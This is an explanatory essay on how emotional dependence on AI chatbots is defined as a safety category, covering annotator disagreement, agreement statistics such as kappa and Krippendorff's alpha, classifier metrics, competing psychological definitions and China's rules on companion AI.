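# Emotional Dependence on AI as a Safety Category: Why It Is Hard to Define, and How Annotator Disagreement Limits Classifiers

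## From a written safety rule to a classifier's score

Emotional dependence on AI is problematic reliance on a chatbot for emotional needs such as comfort or company. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites recent US surveys in which 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice, while 12% of teenagers used them for emotional support. Nguyen and colleagues do not consider such use a problem in itself, but they are concerned about use that becomes compulsive, crowds out other people or weakens the user's own judgement.

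AI developers treat emotional dependence as a safety category, a type of harm that a company describes in a written policy, looks for in conversations and tests its models for. OpenAI, for example, now includes emotional reliance in its standard safety tests. No company has the staff to read millions of conversations, so developers use classifiers, which are programs that label a message or a whole conversation, in the simplest case with "yes" or "no". Developers test a classifier by comparing its labels with the labels people gave the same text. The resulting score measures how closely the two sets of labels match, so it is of little use unless the people's labels are reliable.

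### One conversation, five annotators

In an invented example, a man tells a chatbot late one evening that he has stayed home from a friend's birthday dinner. The chatbot asks why. He answers that small talk wears him out and that people get tired of him, but the chatbot never does. He adds that he talks to it most nights anyway. "Honestly, I like you better than people," he writes. The chatbot replies that it enjoys their talks and hopes he will see his friend soon, and he says good night.

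Five annotators (people who assign labels to text) read this exchange under the same written rule: answer yes if the user relies on the chatbot for emotional needs to a degree that has become a problem. Three answer yes and two answer no. Of the three, one points to the missed dinner, another gives more weight to "most nights", and the third thinks that anyone who prefers a machine's company to a friend's has a problem, whether he feels it or not. Of the two who answer no, one wants more evidence than a single missed dinner. The other is sure that the man prefers the chatbot, but sees nothing wrong with an adult spending his evenings as he likes.

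A better rule would remove some of this disagreement. If the rule stated how many cancelled plans count as evidence, or whether frequency counts at all, the annotators who differ over the dinner and over "most nights" could look up the answer. These additions would not settle the disagreement between the annotator who thinks it is bad for anyone to prefer a machine and the annotator who thinks it is the man's own business. Both understand the text and the rule but judge by different standards. A stricter rule could make them give the same label by saying that a stated preference for the chatbot always counts, but the label would then reflect the values of whoever wrote the rule.

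### From the policy to the reference label

A rule like this usually begins as a sentence in a company's policy, such as "the model should not foster emotional dependence". That sets a goal, but annotators can't use it to decide how to label a missed dinner. Someone has to turn it into a codebook, a document of definitions, inclusions, exclusions and examples that annotators can apply to actual text. This takes considerable work. For their study of companion chatbots, Nguyen and colleagues screened 417 publications, kept 44, and used them to identify 14 behaviours that a reader can look for in a transcript. Five of the researchers then tested the codebook on five transcripts in two rounds, discussing their disagreements and clarifying the guidelines after each round. Pilot rounds like these are the stage at which better wording can remove disagreement.

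When the real labelling starts, annotators have to work alone. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) lists the conditions that Klaus Krippendorff, a theorist of content analysis (the systematic coding of texts), set for measuring whether coders agree: written instructions fixed in advance, stated criteria for choosing the coders, and coders who do not confer. Coders who discuss their cases will agree more often, but their agreement no longer shows whether other people would apply the written rules the same way. Artstein and Poesio see a similar danger in coders who have long worked together, since they may agree because they know the purpose of the research. This concern applies to Nguyen and colleagues, whose coders were all authors of the paper. Three to five of them labelled each transcript independently, and the agreement figures are based on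 labels given before any discussion, as they should be. Hired annotators with only the codebook might still agree less.

Aggregation then combines several labels into one. Nguyen and colleagues let their coders review and dispute the combined labels, then kept each code that a majority supported. Majority vote is the usual method, though there are others. For the man who stayed home, it produces a "yes", which becomes the reference label against which developers score a classifier. Researchers often call this label ground truth. It doesn't record that two annotators answered no, so a conversation on which all five agreed would have the same label. Small procedural details also affect the result. Nguyen and colleagues assigned coders according to who was available, and when four coders split two against two, the code lacks a majority and is counted as absent.

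### Where human labels enter

In the older design, a developer trains a model on a large set of labelled examples to match the labels as closely as possible, then tests it on labelled examples held back from training. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe content, as a system that learns from human labels, and adds that evaluation benchmarks also rely on human ratings. Training and evaluation both assume that human judgements, suitably aggregated, give a valid signal, and the paper finds that developers rarely test this assumption. A model trained on the majority label for the man's conversation receives a plain "yes", with the same weight as any other "yes".

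Developers can also skip the training and give the codebook to a general-purpose language model as a prompt, but they still need human labels to test how well it works. Nguyen and colleagues prompted three openly available models (Gemma, Kimi and GLM) to detect each of the 14 behaviours, and scored every run against human labels. In some runs the prompt also contained seven labelled examples, always from other users' conversations. The headline result for each behaviour is the best of many combinations of model and prompt. Because the researchers used the same labels to choose that combination and to score it, the published scores are somewhat inflated.

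*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users with suicidal thoughts turn down a referral to other help, used a lighter check. A prompted model coded the replies, and one member of the research team coded a sample of them without seeing the model's codes or the chatbots' names. Several of the behaviours being studied were uncommon, so the team drew 32 replies from each of three groups in which the model had found one, and 15 at random from the rest. Eleven of these were used for practice, leaving 100. Oversampling was sensible because a random 100 might have contained hardly any of the behaviours, but it tilts the sample towards cases the model had found, so the check is better at exposing false alarms than misses. With only one human coder, we also can't tell whether a second would have agreed with the first or with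 the model.

*Beyond Feeling Better* (2026) uses AI models instead of people at this stage. Its reliability test compared four sets of labels for 40 turns of emotional dialogue: one from an AI coder, a blind repeat by the same model, and one each from two other models. Averaged over all pairs of label sets, the labels matched about three-quarters of the time. As the paper acknowledges, this is evidence about consistency among AI coders. It bears on reliability, which is how closely repeated or independent measurements agree, but doesn't establish validity, which is how well a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. People can also agree and be wrong, since, as Artstein and Poesio point out, two observers of an event may share a prejudice.

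### What the score counts

Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 1,000 conversations, of which 50 carry the reference label "yes".

| | Reference label yes | Reference label no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier output yes | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Classifier output no | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Five quantities come out of these counts:

- Prevalence is the share of all items that belong to the category: 50 of 1,000, or 5%.
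- Accuracy is the share of items on which the classifier matches the reference label: 970 of 1,000, or 97%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that the reference label confirms: 40 of 60, or 67%.
- Recall is the share of reference-label cases that the classifier catches: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- F1 combines the last two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.73. It is high only when both are high.

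Accuracy is close to useless for a rare category. A program that answered "no" to everything would score 95% on this test and catch nobody. Every detector that Nguyen and colleagues tried missed every instance of two behaviours. One is a user's suggestion that, with the AI there, he has no need to talk to other people, which is close to what the man in the example wrote. The other is compulsive returning to the chatbot. Their test sets held one positive for every four negatives, so a detector that always answered "no" would reach 80% accuracy, with an F1 of zero. They also report macro-F1, the average of the F1 for presence and the F1 for absence. Its best value for these two behaviours was 0.444, which is what always answering "no" would score at that ratio. The two behaviours were also the rarest in the data, with five instances and one, so the failure is weak evidence about how a detector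 would do with more examples.

The same classifier has higher precision on data with a higher proportion of positives. The classifier in the table catches 80% of the positives and wrongly flags about 2% of the negatives. With one positive for every four negatives, those rates would raise its precision from 67% to about 90%. Nguyen and colleagues fixed the ratio of positives to negatives to compare common and uncommon behaviours fairly, and they warn readers not to take the resulting precision as an estimate for ordinary conversations.

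Prevalence depends on whether one counts conversations or messages. In their data, 63.2% of the 114 conversations contained at least one of the 14 behaviours, but only 9.8% of the users' messages did. Both figures come from users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI who agreed to donate their chats, and neither generalises to all chatbot users.

### Agreement between annotators

All the numbers in the last section were calculated as if the reference label were correct. Researchers judge how far to trust that label by measuring how often annotators agree with one another. Pairwise agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. With more than two annotators, agreement on an item is the share of pairs that gave the same label. Five people form ten pairs. In the vote on the man's conversation, the three who answered yes make three agreeing pairs and the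 two who answered no make one, so agreement is 4 out of 10, or 0.4. That is the lowest possible agreement when five people answer a yes-or-no question, and a four-to-one vote gives 0.6.

Raw agreement has a weakness, which is that some of it would arise if nobody read the text. Two annotators who each answered "yes" to a random tenth of the conversations would still agree on most of them, because both would nearly always answer "no". Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, takes out the part that chance would supply:

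κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the product of the two annotators' rates of "yes" plus the product of their rates of "no". Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it equals chance agreement, and negative when it is lower.

Now let two annotators label 100 conversations and agree on 90 of them. How good that is depends on where the agreement lies.

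| | Dependence rare | Dependence common |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer yes | 5 | 45 |
| Both answer no | 85 | 45 |
| They disagree (5 each way) | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Each annotator's rate of yes | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Chance agreement | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

When dependence is rare, chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. When it is common, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. *The Kappa Statistic* (Di Eugenio and Glass, 2004) compares the balanced case with one even more lopsided than the rare case, in which two coders agreed 90 times on one label and never on the other. Raw agreement is still 90%, but kappa falls slightly below zero.

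### Why rare categories depress kappa

If nearly every conversation is a "no", two annotators will mostly agree by chance, and skill can raise their agreement only slightly above that level. In the rare case, skill can add at most 0.18, and ten disagreements remove more than half of that. In the balanced case, it can add up to 0.50, and the same ten disagreements remove a fifth.

Artstein and Poesio give a version of the formula that shows what kappa then measures. Let δ be the share of items that both annotators label "yes", and ε half the share on which they disagree. If the two use "yes" equally often,

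κ = δ / (δ + ε) − ε / (1 − (δ + ε)).

For a rare category, the subtracted term is small, so the result is close to δ / (δ + ε), the proportion of one annotator's "yes" labels that the other annotator shares. In the rare-category example, that proportion is 5 out of 10, and subtracting 0.06 gives the 0.44. The 85 conversations that both annotators found harmless barely affect the result.

In real data, kappa can be close to zero even when raters nearly always agree. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to 20 extracts from medical records. On one item they agreed 97% of the time, but a version of kappa for several raters was 0.027 because almost every answer was the same.

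Researchers have disputed for decades whether this behaviour is a fault. Di Eugenio and Glass wanted to conclude that the coders in both of their examples agreed substantially, and they recommended reporting a second figure alongside kappa. This figure is twice the observed agreement minus one, which ignores prevalence and equals 0.80 in both examples. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* reports the objection that kappa's idea of chance assumes annotators always guess, which poorly describes people reading with care. An alternative coefficient, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance differently. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) explain in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that AC1 stays closer to raw agreement when prevalence is far from one half. For the rare case above, it is 0.88.

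Artstein and Poesio defend the low value because even careless annotators agree often when one label dominates. They argue that reliability should be judged by agreement on the rare label. This seems the better argument for emotional dependence, since the rare "yes" is what a developer wants to find. In the example where dependence is rare, at least one annotator suspected it in 15 conversations but both did in only 5, which a coefficient of 0.88 would not show.

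Geijer and colleagues are right, though, to warn that kappa values from different studies are not comparable, because each depends on the prevalence in its own data. A team that fills its trial set with likely cases of dependence will tend to report a higher kappa than a team that samples ordinary traffic, even if the codebook and the annotators are the same. Kappa can be low because dependence is rare, but *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that the same effect appears when one rater leans towards one answer, as an annotator with firm views about machines and friendship might well do.

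Researchers also don't agree on how to interpret the number. A kappa of 0.44 is "moderate" on the scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, but "weak" on McHugh's stricter scale, which *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* sets out. *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment* uses the Landis and Koch scale, but first notes that they called their own divisions arbitrary.

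### Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation

Cohen's kappa in its basic form needs two annotators who both label every item. Few labelling projects are set up that way, and many use Krippendorff's alpha, defined as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. According to *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024), alpha accepts any number of raters, works with missing labels, and can treat a disagreement between ratings of 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5. Rarity affects alpha much as it affects kappa, and alpha is 0.45 for the rare case above. By convention, 0.80 is the threshold for reliable data and 0.67 is the lowest value that permits even tentative conclusions. Krippendorff proposed the lower figure with much hesitation, according to Artstein and Poesio, and later described 0.80 itself as a rather low standard.

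Nguyen and colleagues report a median alpha of 0.73 for their overreliance behaviours, which is inside the tentative band. However, they count a code as satisfactory from 0.60, and only 12 of the 36 codes for which they could calculate alpha (some of them for harms rather than overreliance) passed 0.80. They also report a median raw agreement of 74.3% for the overreliance behaviours, which is hard to reconcile with the alpha. Chance agreement on a yes-or-no label is at least 50%, so 74.3% agreement between pairs of annotators would limit alpha to about 0.49. Perhaps the raw figure counts only unanimous decisions, or covers a different set of messages. Alpha also does not distinguish systematic from random disagreement, as Geijer and colleagues note. Two annotators who make occasional mistakes can produce the same alpha as two who consistently apply different standards, but only the first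 pair would gain from clearer instructions.

Researchers often use the intraclass correlation to measure agreement on numerical ratings, such as a score from 1 to 5 for how dependent a user seems. It is the share of all variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the items; the rest comes from the raters and from error. Interpreting the figure requires knowing four choices that Geijer and colleagues list: whether the same raters scored everything, whether they stand for a larger pool of raters, whether the figure describes one rater or the average of several, and whether raters must give the same scores or only rank the items alike. Jafari and colleagues, who had three psychiatrists rate chatbot replies, report 0.27 for a single rater and 0.53 for the average of the three. The second figure is higher because averaging cancels some of the differences between raters. They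 use cut-offs from the psychologist Domenic Cicchetti, who calls values under 0.40 poor, 0.40 to 0.59 fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good and anything higher excellent, so the same ratings are poor by one figure and fair by the other. Another common scale sets the cut-off for "poor" at 0.50. According to AgreeStat's handbook, which presents one of the proposed scales, the literature contains no known standard of acceptability for these coefficients.

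## What "emotional dependence on AI" is taken to mean

The five annotators in the birthday-dinner example had to judge whether a man's reliance on a chatbot had become a problem, but their rule didn't define what counts as one. Companies, psychologists and lawmakers have each tried to define it, often under different names. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that researchers use "dependence", "addiction", "compulsive use" and "overreliance" almost interchangeably. Some researchers treat dependence and addiction as synonyms, while others keep "addiction" for serious damage to health or social life and use "dependence" for milder trouble, such as poor time management. Three studies use "dependence" and "overreliance" as synonyms without defining either, and one study of "problematic use" is about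 plagiarism and cheating.

Dagnino and colleagues sort research on dependence on AI into studies of addiction or compulsive use, studies of people who hand their thinking over to AI, and studies of emotional dependence. These groups overlap. The same user can fit both addiction and emotional dependence, because addiction is a theory of what has gone wrong with a habit, while emotional dependence describes what a person relies on the AI for.

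### Cost to the user or loss of control

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it was adding emotional reliance to the baseline safety tests for its future models. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) separates healthy engagement from concerning patterns and gives one example of a concerning pattern, "exclusive attachment to the model" at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. To fit this example, the attachment has to be exclusive and the user has to lose something by it.

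OpenAI does not apply both conditions consistently. Its estimate of how many users are affected counts signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment", with no mention of exclusivity or loss. Its example of a conversation indicating emotional reliance doesn't mention loss either. In that example, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people, which is almost the same sentence the man who missed the dinner wrote. OpenAI says ChatGPT should accept the compliment kindly, add that it is there to supplement what people give and not to replace them, and ask what makes talking to it easier.

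OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the baseline test, in which a grading model checks ChatGPT's replies for content that company policy forbids in connection with "unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT". The grader can do this without deciding whether the user is dependent. For example, it can recognize a reply that discourages a user from seeing friends. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 and the October version scored 0.976, on conversations that OpenAI chose because its existing models handled them badly. The high October score is therefore weak evidence of how well OpenAI can identify dependent users.

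Nguyen and colleagues start from the user's behaviour. They define emotional reliance as the extent to which people turn to an AI for emotional support and regulation, and speak of overreliance once it becomes compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing. They looked for qualities of this kind because they saw no defensible limit on the amount. In research on AI-assisted decisions, overreliance has a fairly clear test: the AI was wrong and the user accepted its answer anyway. Nothing similar exists for comfort, and a limit based on intensity alone would require someone to decide how much comfort from an AI is too much. (Their definition does still include reliance that becomes "increasingly intense".)

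Nguyen and colleagues join these qualities with "or", so any one of them is enough, whereas OpenAI's example requires both exclusivity and harm. Nguyen and colleagues record harm separately, and found it in about a tenth of the conversations they studied, far fewer than showed signs of overreliance. But their behaviours and harms overlap, because they list emotional dependence on the AI as a behaviour and "dependency" as a harm. An annotator who reads that a user relies on the chatbot every day could plausibly record either or both.

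### Frequent use, intimacy and loneliness

*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* treats dependence as a matter of how strongly a person relies on the chatbot to handle distress and whether that person still controls the habit. It points out that similar amounts of use can reflect casual enjoyment, some extra reassurance, or a central role for the chatbot in managing emotions. Hours of use would therefore not be enough to identify dependence, though they would be the easiest thing to measure.

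Intimacy is also a poor indicator of emotional dependence. Someone can flirt with a chatbot or tell it secrets and hardly notice a week without it. Conversely, Nguyen and colleagues observe that a user may keep returning to a system to calm down without thinking of it as a relationship.

Loneliness is hard to separate from dependence because it may be a cause, a result, or the thing the chatbot relieves. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review from relationship science, describes a survey of 404 people in which longer chatbot sessions were associated with more problematic use, which was in turn associated with greater loneliness. The review suggests that intense use might therefore make loneliness worse. But the survey questioned people only once, so lonelier people may simply have talked for longer.

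Psychologists usually measure dependence by asking users about themselves. LLM-D12, a questionnaire on dependency on language models, separates instrumental dependency, which concerns tasks, from relational dependency, which is emotional. This distinction is useful to a safety team because only relational dependency belongs in this category. The category would include someone who can't get through an evening without a chatbot, but not a programmer who can't work without one. The distinction does not settle how high a score must be before the dependency is a problem.

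Almost all the studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed were surveys, many with questions the researchers had written themselves, and only one used a rubric for observing behaviour. More than half sampled college or university students. Users' reports can differ widely from what others see in their chats. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study of students in which 92.9% showed companionship-style behaviour in their conversation logs but only 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. The paper concludes that students underestimate their emotional engagement, but the researchers may also have counted ordinary friendliness as companionship. Either way, a classifier built to match transcript labels and a self-report scale could pick out largely different people.

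### Addiction, attachment or grief

A behavioural addiction is an addiction to an activity, such as gambling, rather than a substance. Psychologists commonly look for six components: the activity dominates the person's thoughts, changes their mood, takes increasing amounts to have the same effect, causes withdrawal when it stops, conflicts with the rest of their life, and returns after attempts to quit. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes users addicted to escapist roleplay, to artificial companions, or to asking one question after another. According to Neuroscience News, the study compared hundreds of users' experiences with the six components.

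This model includes some people who are not emotionally dependent on AI and excludes some who are. It includes someone who stays up until 4 a.m. asking a chatbot about Roman roads, with no wish for comfort, but not someone who relies on a chatbot for comfort every day and could stop tomorrow.

Attachment theory, which was first developed to explain children's bonds with their caregivers, treats attachment as normal and usually healthy. In a true attachment, a person wants to be near the other, turns to them in distress, relies on them as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when separated. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, interviewed in *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), considers attachment to an AI "not problematic per se" and thinks it can make people more resilient, but he worries that it leaves them exposed to whatever the company behind the AI does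 next. *What is Digital Attachment?* proposes a separate name for such bonds to distinguish them from addiction and from the one-sided ties people form with media figures.

There is not yet much evidence for either theory as applied to AI. In a critical narrative review for *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues examined what researchers had measured in 12 original studies, whatever they called it. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports their conclusion that the studies do not show either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They found that involvement varied widely, with no single path from warm feelings to disorder. By their criteria, seeking reassurance from a chatbot is not in itself a disorder, but use becomes problematic when people lose control of it,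 let it crowd out other priorities, or continue despite conflict and harm.

The review covers only 12 studies, two of them preprints. The reviewers lost the records of their first database search and had to rebuild the set of studies, which they don't claim is complete. The literature runs from 2010 to 2025, so it mixes robots and scripted chatbots with current language models. One study surveyed students who used Replika and found that 90% reported loneliness and 90% reported moderate to high social support from the chatbot, but these figures don't measure attachment or addiction. All this is a good reason to avoid the word "addiction" in a safety policy, but it isn't evidence that nobody is addicted to a chatbot. A company may also reasonably want to detect reliance that falls well short of a disorder.

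Dependence fits neither theory neatly. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) describes emotional dependency between people as excessive reliance that "may involve" compulsive behaviour and the displacement of other support. For dependency on AI, it treats compulsion and displacement as characteristic features. It also states that the evidence has not established emotional dependency on companion AI as a clinical disorder.

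The theories differ most clearly on what happens when a company changes its chatbot. In February 2023 an update removed erotic roleplay from Replika, and in August 2025 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's model with one that many users found colder. De Freitas and his colleagues analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT, and users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". De Freitas acknowledges that Reddit users are not typical of chatbot users, and the study could classify what they wrote but not assess their health.

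On the attachment view, these people were suffering from separation. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* instead treats the grief and anger over Replika as similar to withdrawal, a sign of something like addiction even if no clinician could diagnose it. Alcívar Ponce and colleagues call the reaction parasocial grief and consider it legitimate suffering, made worse because others dismiss it. A post that says "I miss her and I can't cope" fits all three interpretations. Telling them apart would require knowing what role the chatbot played in the writer's life before the update, which a post about the loss may not mention.

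### The wording of China's rules

Chinese law now forbids companies from inducing emotional dependence. The Cyberspace Administration of China (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) published draft rules on human-like interactive AI on 27 December 2025. It issued the final Interim Measures with four other agencies on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. Carnegie Endowment (2026) had noted that the draft's effect would depend on whether it covered only companion apps or virtually all chatbots. The final text is narrower than the draft. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), it covers services that simulate a human personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction, and exempts customer service, work assistants and educational tools that don't provide such interaction.

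The draft Measures required providers to assess each user's emotions and degree of dependence, and to intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction. The final Measures drop the duty to assess dependence but add a ban on inducing it. Providers must still be able to warn of excessive dependence, and when they notice a user tending towards it, they must display a prominent reminder that the conversation comes from an AI. Every user also gets a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use. Neither version defines the dependence that providers must respond to.

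Readers of the Measures in translation can't be sure whether the ban requires harm. In Latham & Watkins' summary, the forbidden conduct is excessively catering to users, inducing emotional dependency or addiction, "and" damaging their real relationships. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) uses "or" instead. シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's full translation, describes a single course of conduct in which a provider panders to users, induces dependence and so damages their relationships. The "and" wording would allow a provider to induce dependence as long as the user's relationships weren't damaged, while the "or" wording would ban excessive catering by itself.

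Better drafting would fix that problem. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the Measures for imprecise concepts and recommend a general definition of the core terms followed by listed examples, as in a codebook. Countries also differ in a deeper way that drafting won't resolve. 辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares the Chinese draft with laws in New York and California. On this reading, the American laws let users decide what kind of relationship to have with an AI and intervene only in extremes such as suicide and self-harm, while Chinese regulators treat users as vulnerable within such a relationship and want to protect their ties to other people. The annotators who judged the man's preference for his chatbot by different standards were divided in much the same way.

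### Five users

Five invented users show how much depends on the choice of definition.

- A housebound woman, whose illness leaves her with one visitor a week, talks to a companion chatbot for three hours at a stretch. It is her main source of comfort. She can stop when she likes and would rather have human company.
- A man talks to a chatbot for half an hour every night. He has a partner, a job and close friends, and neglects none of them.
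- A widower whose wife died two months ago turns to a chatbot whenever grief comes over him. He has stopped returning his friends' calls.
- A student spends whole evenings in a fantasy romance with a chatbot, in which her character swears she can't live without his. The student herself has twice tried to quit and is behind with her coursework.
- A woman who has talked to the same chatbot daily for a year cries for days after an update changes its manner. She still goes to work and sees her friends.

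The table applies each definition as its wording stands. "No verdict" means that the wording doesn't settle the case on these facts.

| Definition | Housebound | Nightly | Bereaved | Role-player | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive attachment at a cost | No verdict: few relationships to lose | No | No verdict: grief may explain the lost contact | No verdict: coursework suffers, but a character may not count as an attachment | No: not exclusive |
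| Compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing reliance | Probably yes: the AI is her main comfort | No | Probably yes: the AI comes before friends | No verdict: purely fictional chats fall outside | No verdict: distress is a warning sign only |
| Relational dependency score | Probably high, no verdict | Could be high, no verdict | Probably high, no verdict | Depends on whether she answers for herself or her character | Probably high before the update, no verdict |
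| Behavioural addiction | No: she controls her use | No | No verdict: control unknown | Yes: failed attempts to quit, conflict with study | No: distress resembles withdrawal, but little else fits |
| China's Measures | No verdict, but time reminders | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict, but time reminders | No verdict |

The nightly user is the easiest case, because nothing in his life has suffered and he shows no sign of compulsion, yet a rule based on frequency would have flagged him. The role-player gets the only firm "yes" in the table, but Nguyen and colleagues would have excluded her chats. They removed 41 of the 155 donated transcripts because these consisted entirely of storytelling, in which a user's words need not reflect her own state of mind. Excluding them is sensible when the evidence is a character's declaration of love, but the role-player's failed attempts to quit are facts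 about her, and they might never appear in the story.

Whether she is emotionally dependent is a separate question. PsyPost reports that in the study by Shen and colleagues, people struggling with escapist roleplay did well when they replaced it with hobbies such as drawing or writing fan fiction. This suggests that many of them wanted the story more than the companionship. But one user said the stories made up for a lack of romantic options in real life, which sounds much more like an emotional need. A codebook could settle the labelling by stating whether words spoken in character count and how to treat messages in which a user breaks character to talk about quitting.

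The widower example needs more facts. If he was always slow to return calls, or if he starts seeing his friends again in the spring, the chatbot probably hasn't displaced anyone. A rule could require the change to last a certain number of months, but an annotator who sees only one evening's transcript would then have to answer "don't know".

Two annotators could know everything about the housebound woman's life and still disagree about her label. One might believe that nobody should have a machine as their main source of comfort, while the other might compare her evenings with the chatbot to the evenings she would have without it and see no problem. As with the man who missed the dinner, the people writing a codebook can settle her label only by taking a side. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that labels for overreliance can carry assumptions about how people ought to seek support, and that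 this matters most for those with few other places to find it. They intend their taxonomy to identify conversations that deserve a closer look in context, and they decline to say how much closeness to an AI is appropriate.

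## Why the category resists a precise definition

Emotional dependence is harder to define than overreliance on factual answers because there is no standard for the right amount of comfort. A chatbot's claim about a train time can be checked against the timetable. Accepting one wrong answer doesn't prove a habit of overreliance, since anyone who trusts a good source will occasionally be misled by it, but a researcher can plant ten wrong answers in an experiment and count how many each person accepts. There is nothing similar to count when a user asks a chatbot to cheer her up. The chatbot may comfort her badly, for example by praising a plan to drop a friend, but that is a fault in the reply, and would be one even if she had never written before, so it doesn't show that she is dependent.

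The missing threshold is one of the difficulties. Better wording solves some, while others need more evidence about the user or a decision about values.

### Amounts without a natural threshold

Most people would worry more about a user who turned to an AI for comfort twenty times in a week than about one who did so twice, but few could name the number at which the problem starts. A single extra visit never seems enough to turn ordinary use into dependence. This is the ancient paradox of the heap, described in *Vagueness* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Ten thousand grains make a heap, and removing one grain never changes that, yet one grain is not a heap. Philosophers call a word vague when it has such borderline cases.

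The mathematician Émile Borel argued in 1907 that whether a given number of grains makes a heap is a "badly put" question if the answer must be yes or no. He proposed describing vague words like "heap" by the probability that someone would apply them, which rises gradually rather than jumping at a cutoff. Emotional dependence could be described the same way. If a user visits a chatbot for comfort twice a week, perhaps 5% of annotators would call the user dependent, rising to half at twelve visits and nearly all at thirty. If so, an even split at twelve visits would not mean that either side had made a mistake.

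Vagueness is also the easiest difficulty to remove. In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) give the example of agreeing to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres tall. A codebook could similarly set the limit at twelve visits, and annotators would agree because they would only have to count. The limit would be arbitrary for users close to it, but would matter little for those far from it.

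### What the transcript leaves out

Two users each end an evening chat with an AI by writing "Talk to you tomorrow." One means it as a casual goodbye. The other has promised himself all week that he would stop these chats, and knows he won't. Because their messages are identical, no rule based on wording can distinguish them.

Nguyen and colleagues avoided guessing at inner states by coding only what users visibly did, such as asking for comfort. Compulsion is harder to code this way because it is a failure of control. The code for compulsive returning had the lowest alpha they report, 0.531, but that figure is unreliable because it rests on only one confirmed instance. Asking users would help, but they don't always know whether they have lost control. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support.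 One participant couldn't remember how the habit had started and noticed it only when wondering why a conversation with the chatbot was so upsetting.

Harm also depends on what the user would have done without the chatbot. Someone who writes "I had a bad day, so I told you instead of my sister" used the chatbot in place of a phone call to her. Someone who writes "I had a bad day, so I told you, as I have no one else" might have had a worse evening without it. Saying that the chatbot harmed a user means comparing the user's life with one that never happened, in which they didn't use it.

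Most of the people Vecchione and colleagues studied used chatbots to fill gaps in their support, at hours when no therapist was available or for worries that seemed too small for a friend or too shameful to say aloud. One had asked a therapy service for a lower price and still couldn't afford it. The researchers warn that apparent overreliance may reflect a lack of other support, but they also describe chatbots gradually displacing friends and therapy. Their study can't establish how often either happens, because it covered only 18 people, all of whom already used chatbots this way every week. Transcripts are a poor source of evidence on this, since users seldom write about the calls they didn't make. Nguyen and colleagues, who recorded a harm only where the dialogue linked it to the AI, found a single instance of displacement.

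A user's circumstances can change what the same words mean. "You're the only one I've talked to today" is unremarkable from someone working a night shift alone, but notable from someone on holiday with their family. In *From Lived Experience to Insight*, Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2025) surveyed 283 people with experience of mental health problems and identified 15 kinds of context that affected how AI behaviour harmed them, including money, personal history and state of mind. Two of the paper's examples are characters based on several people's answers. John, who is restless but coping, gets harmful advice about expressing his anger and loses trust in the AI. Leah, who struggles with her body image, is told to "regain discipline" and comes to physical harm. The survey included only people who had already had a bad experience with AI, so it can show that circumstances matter, but not how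 often they turn a harmless conversation into a harmful one.

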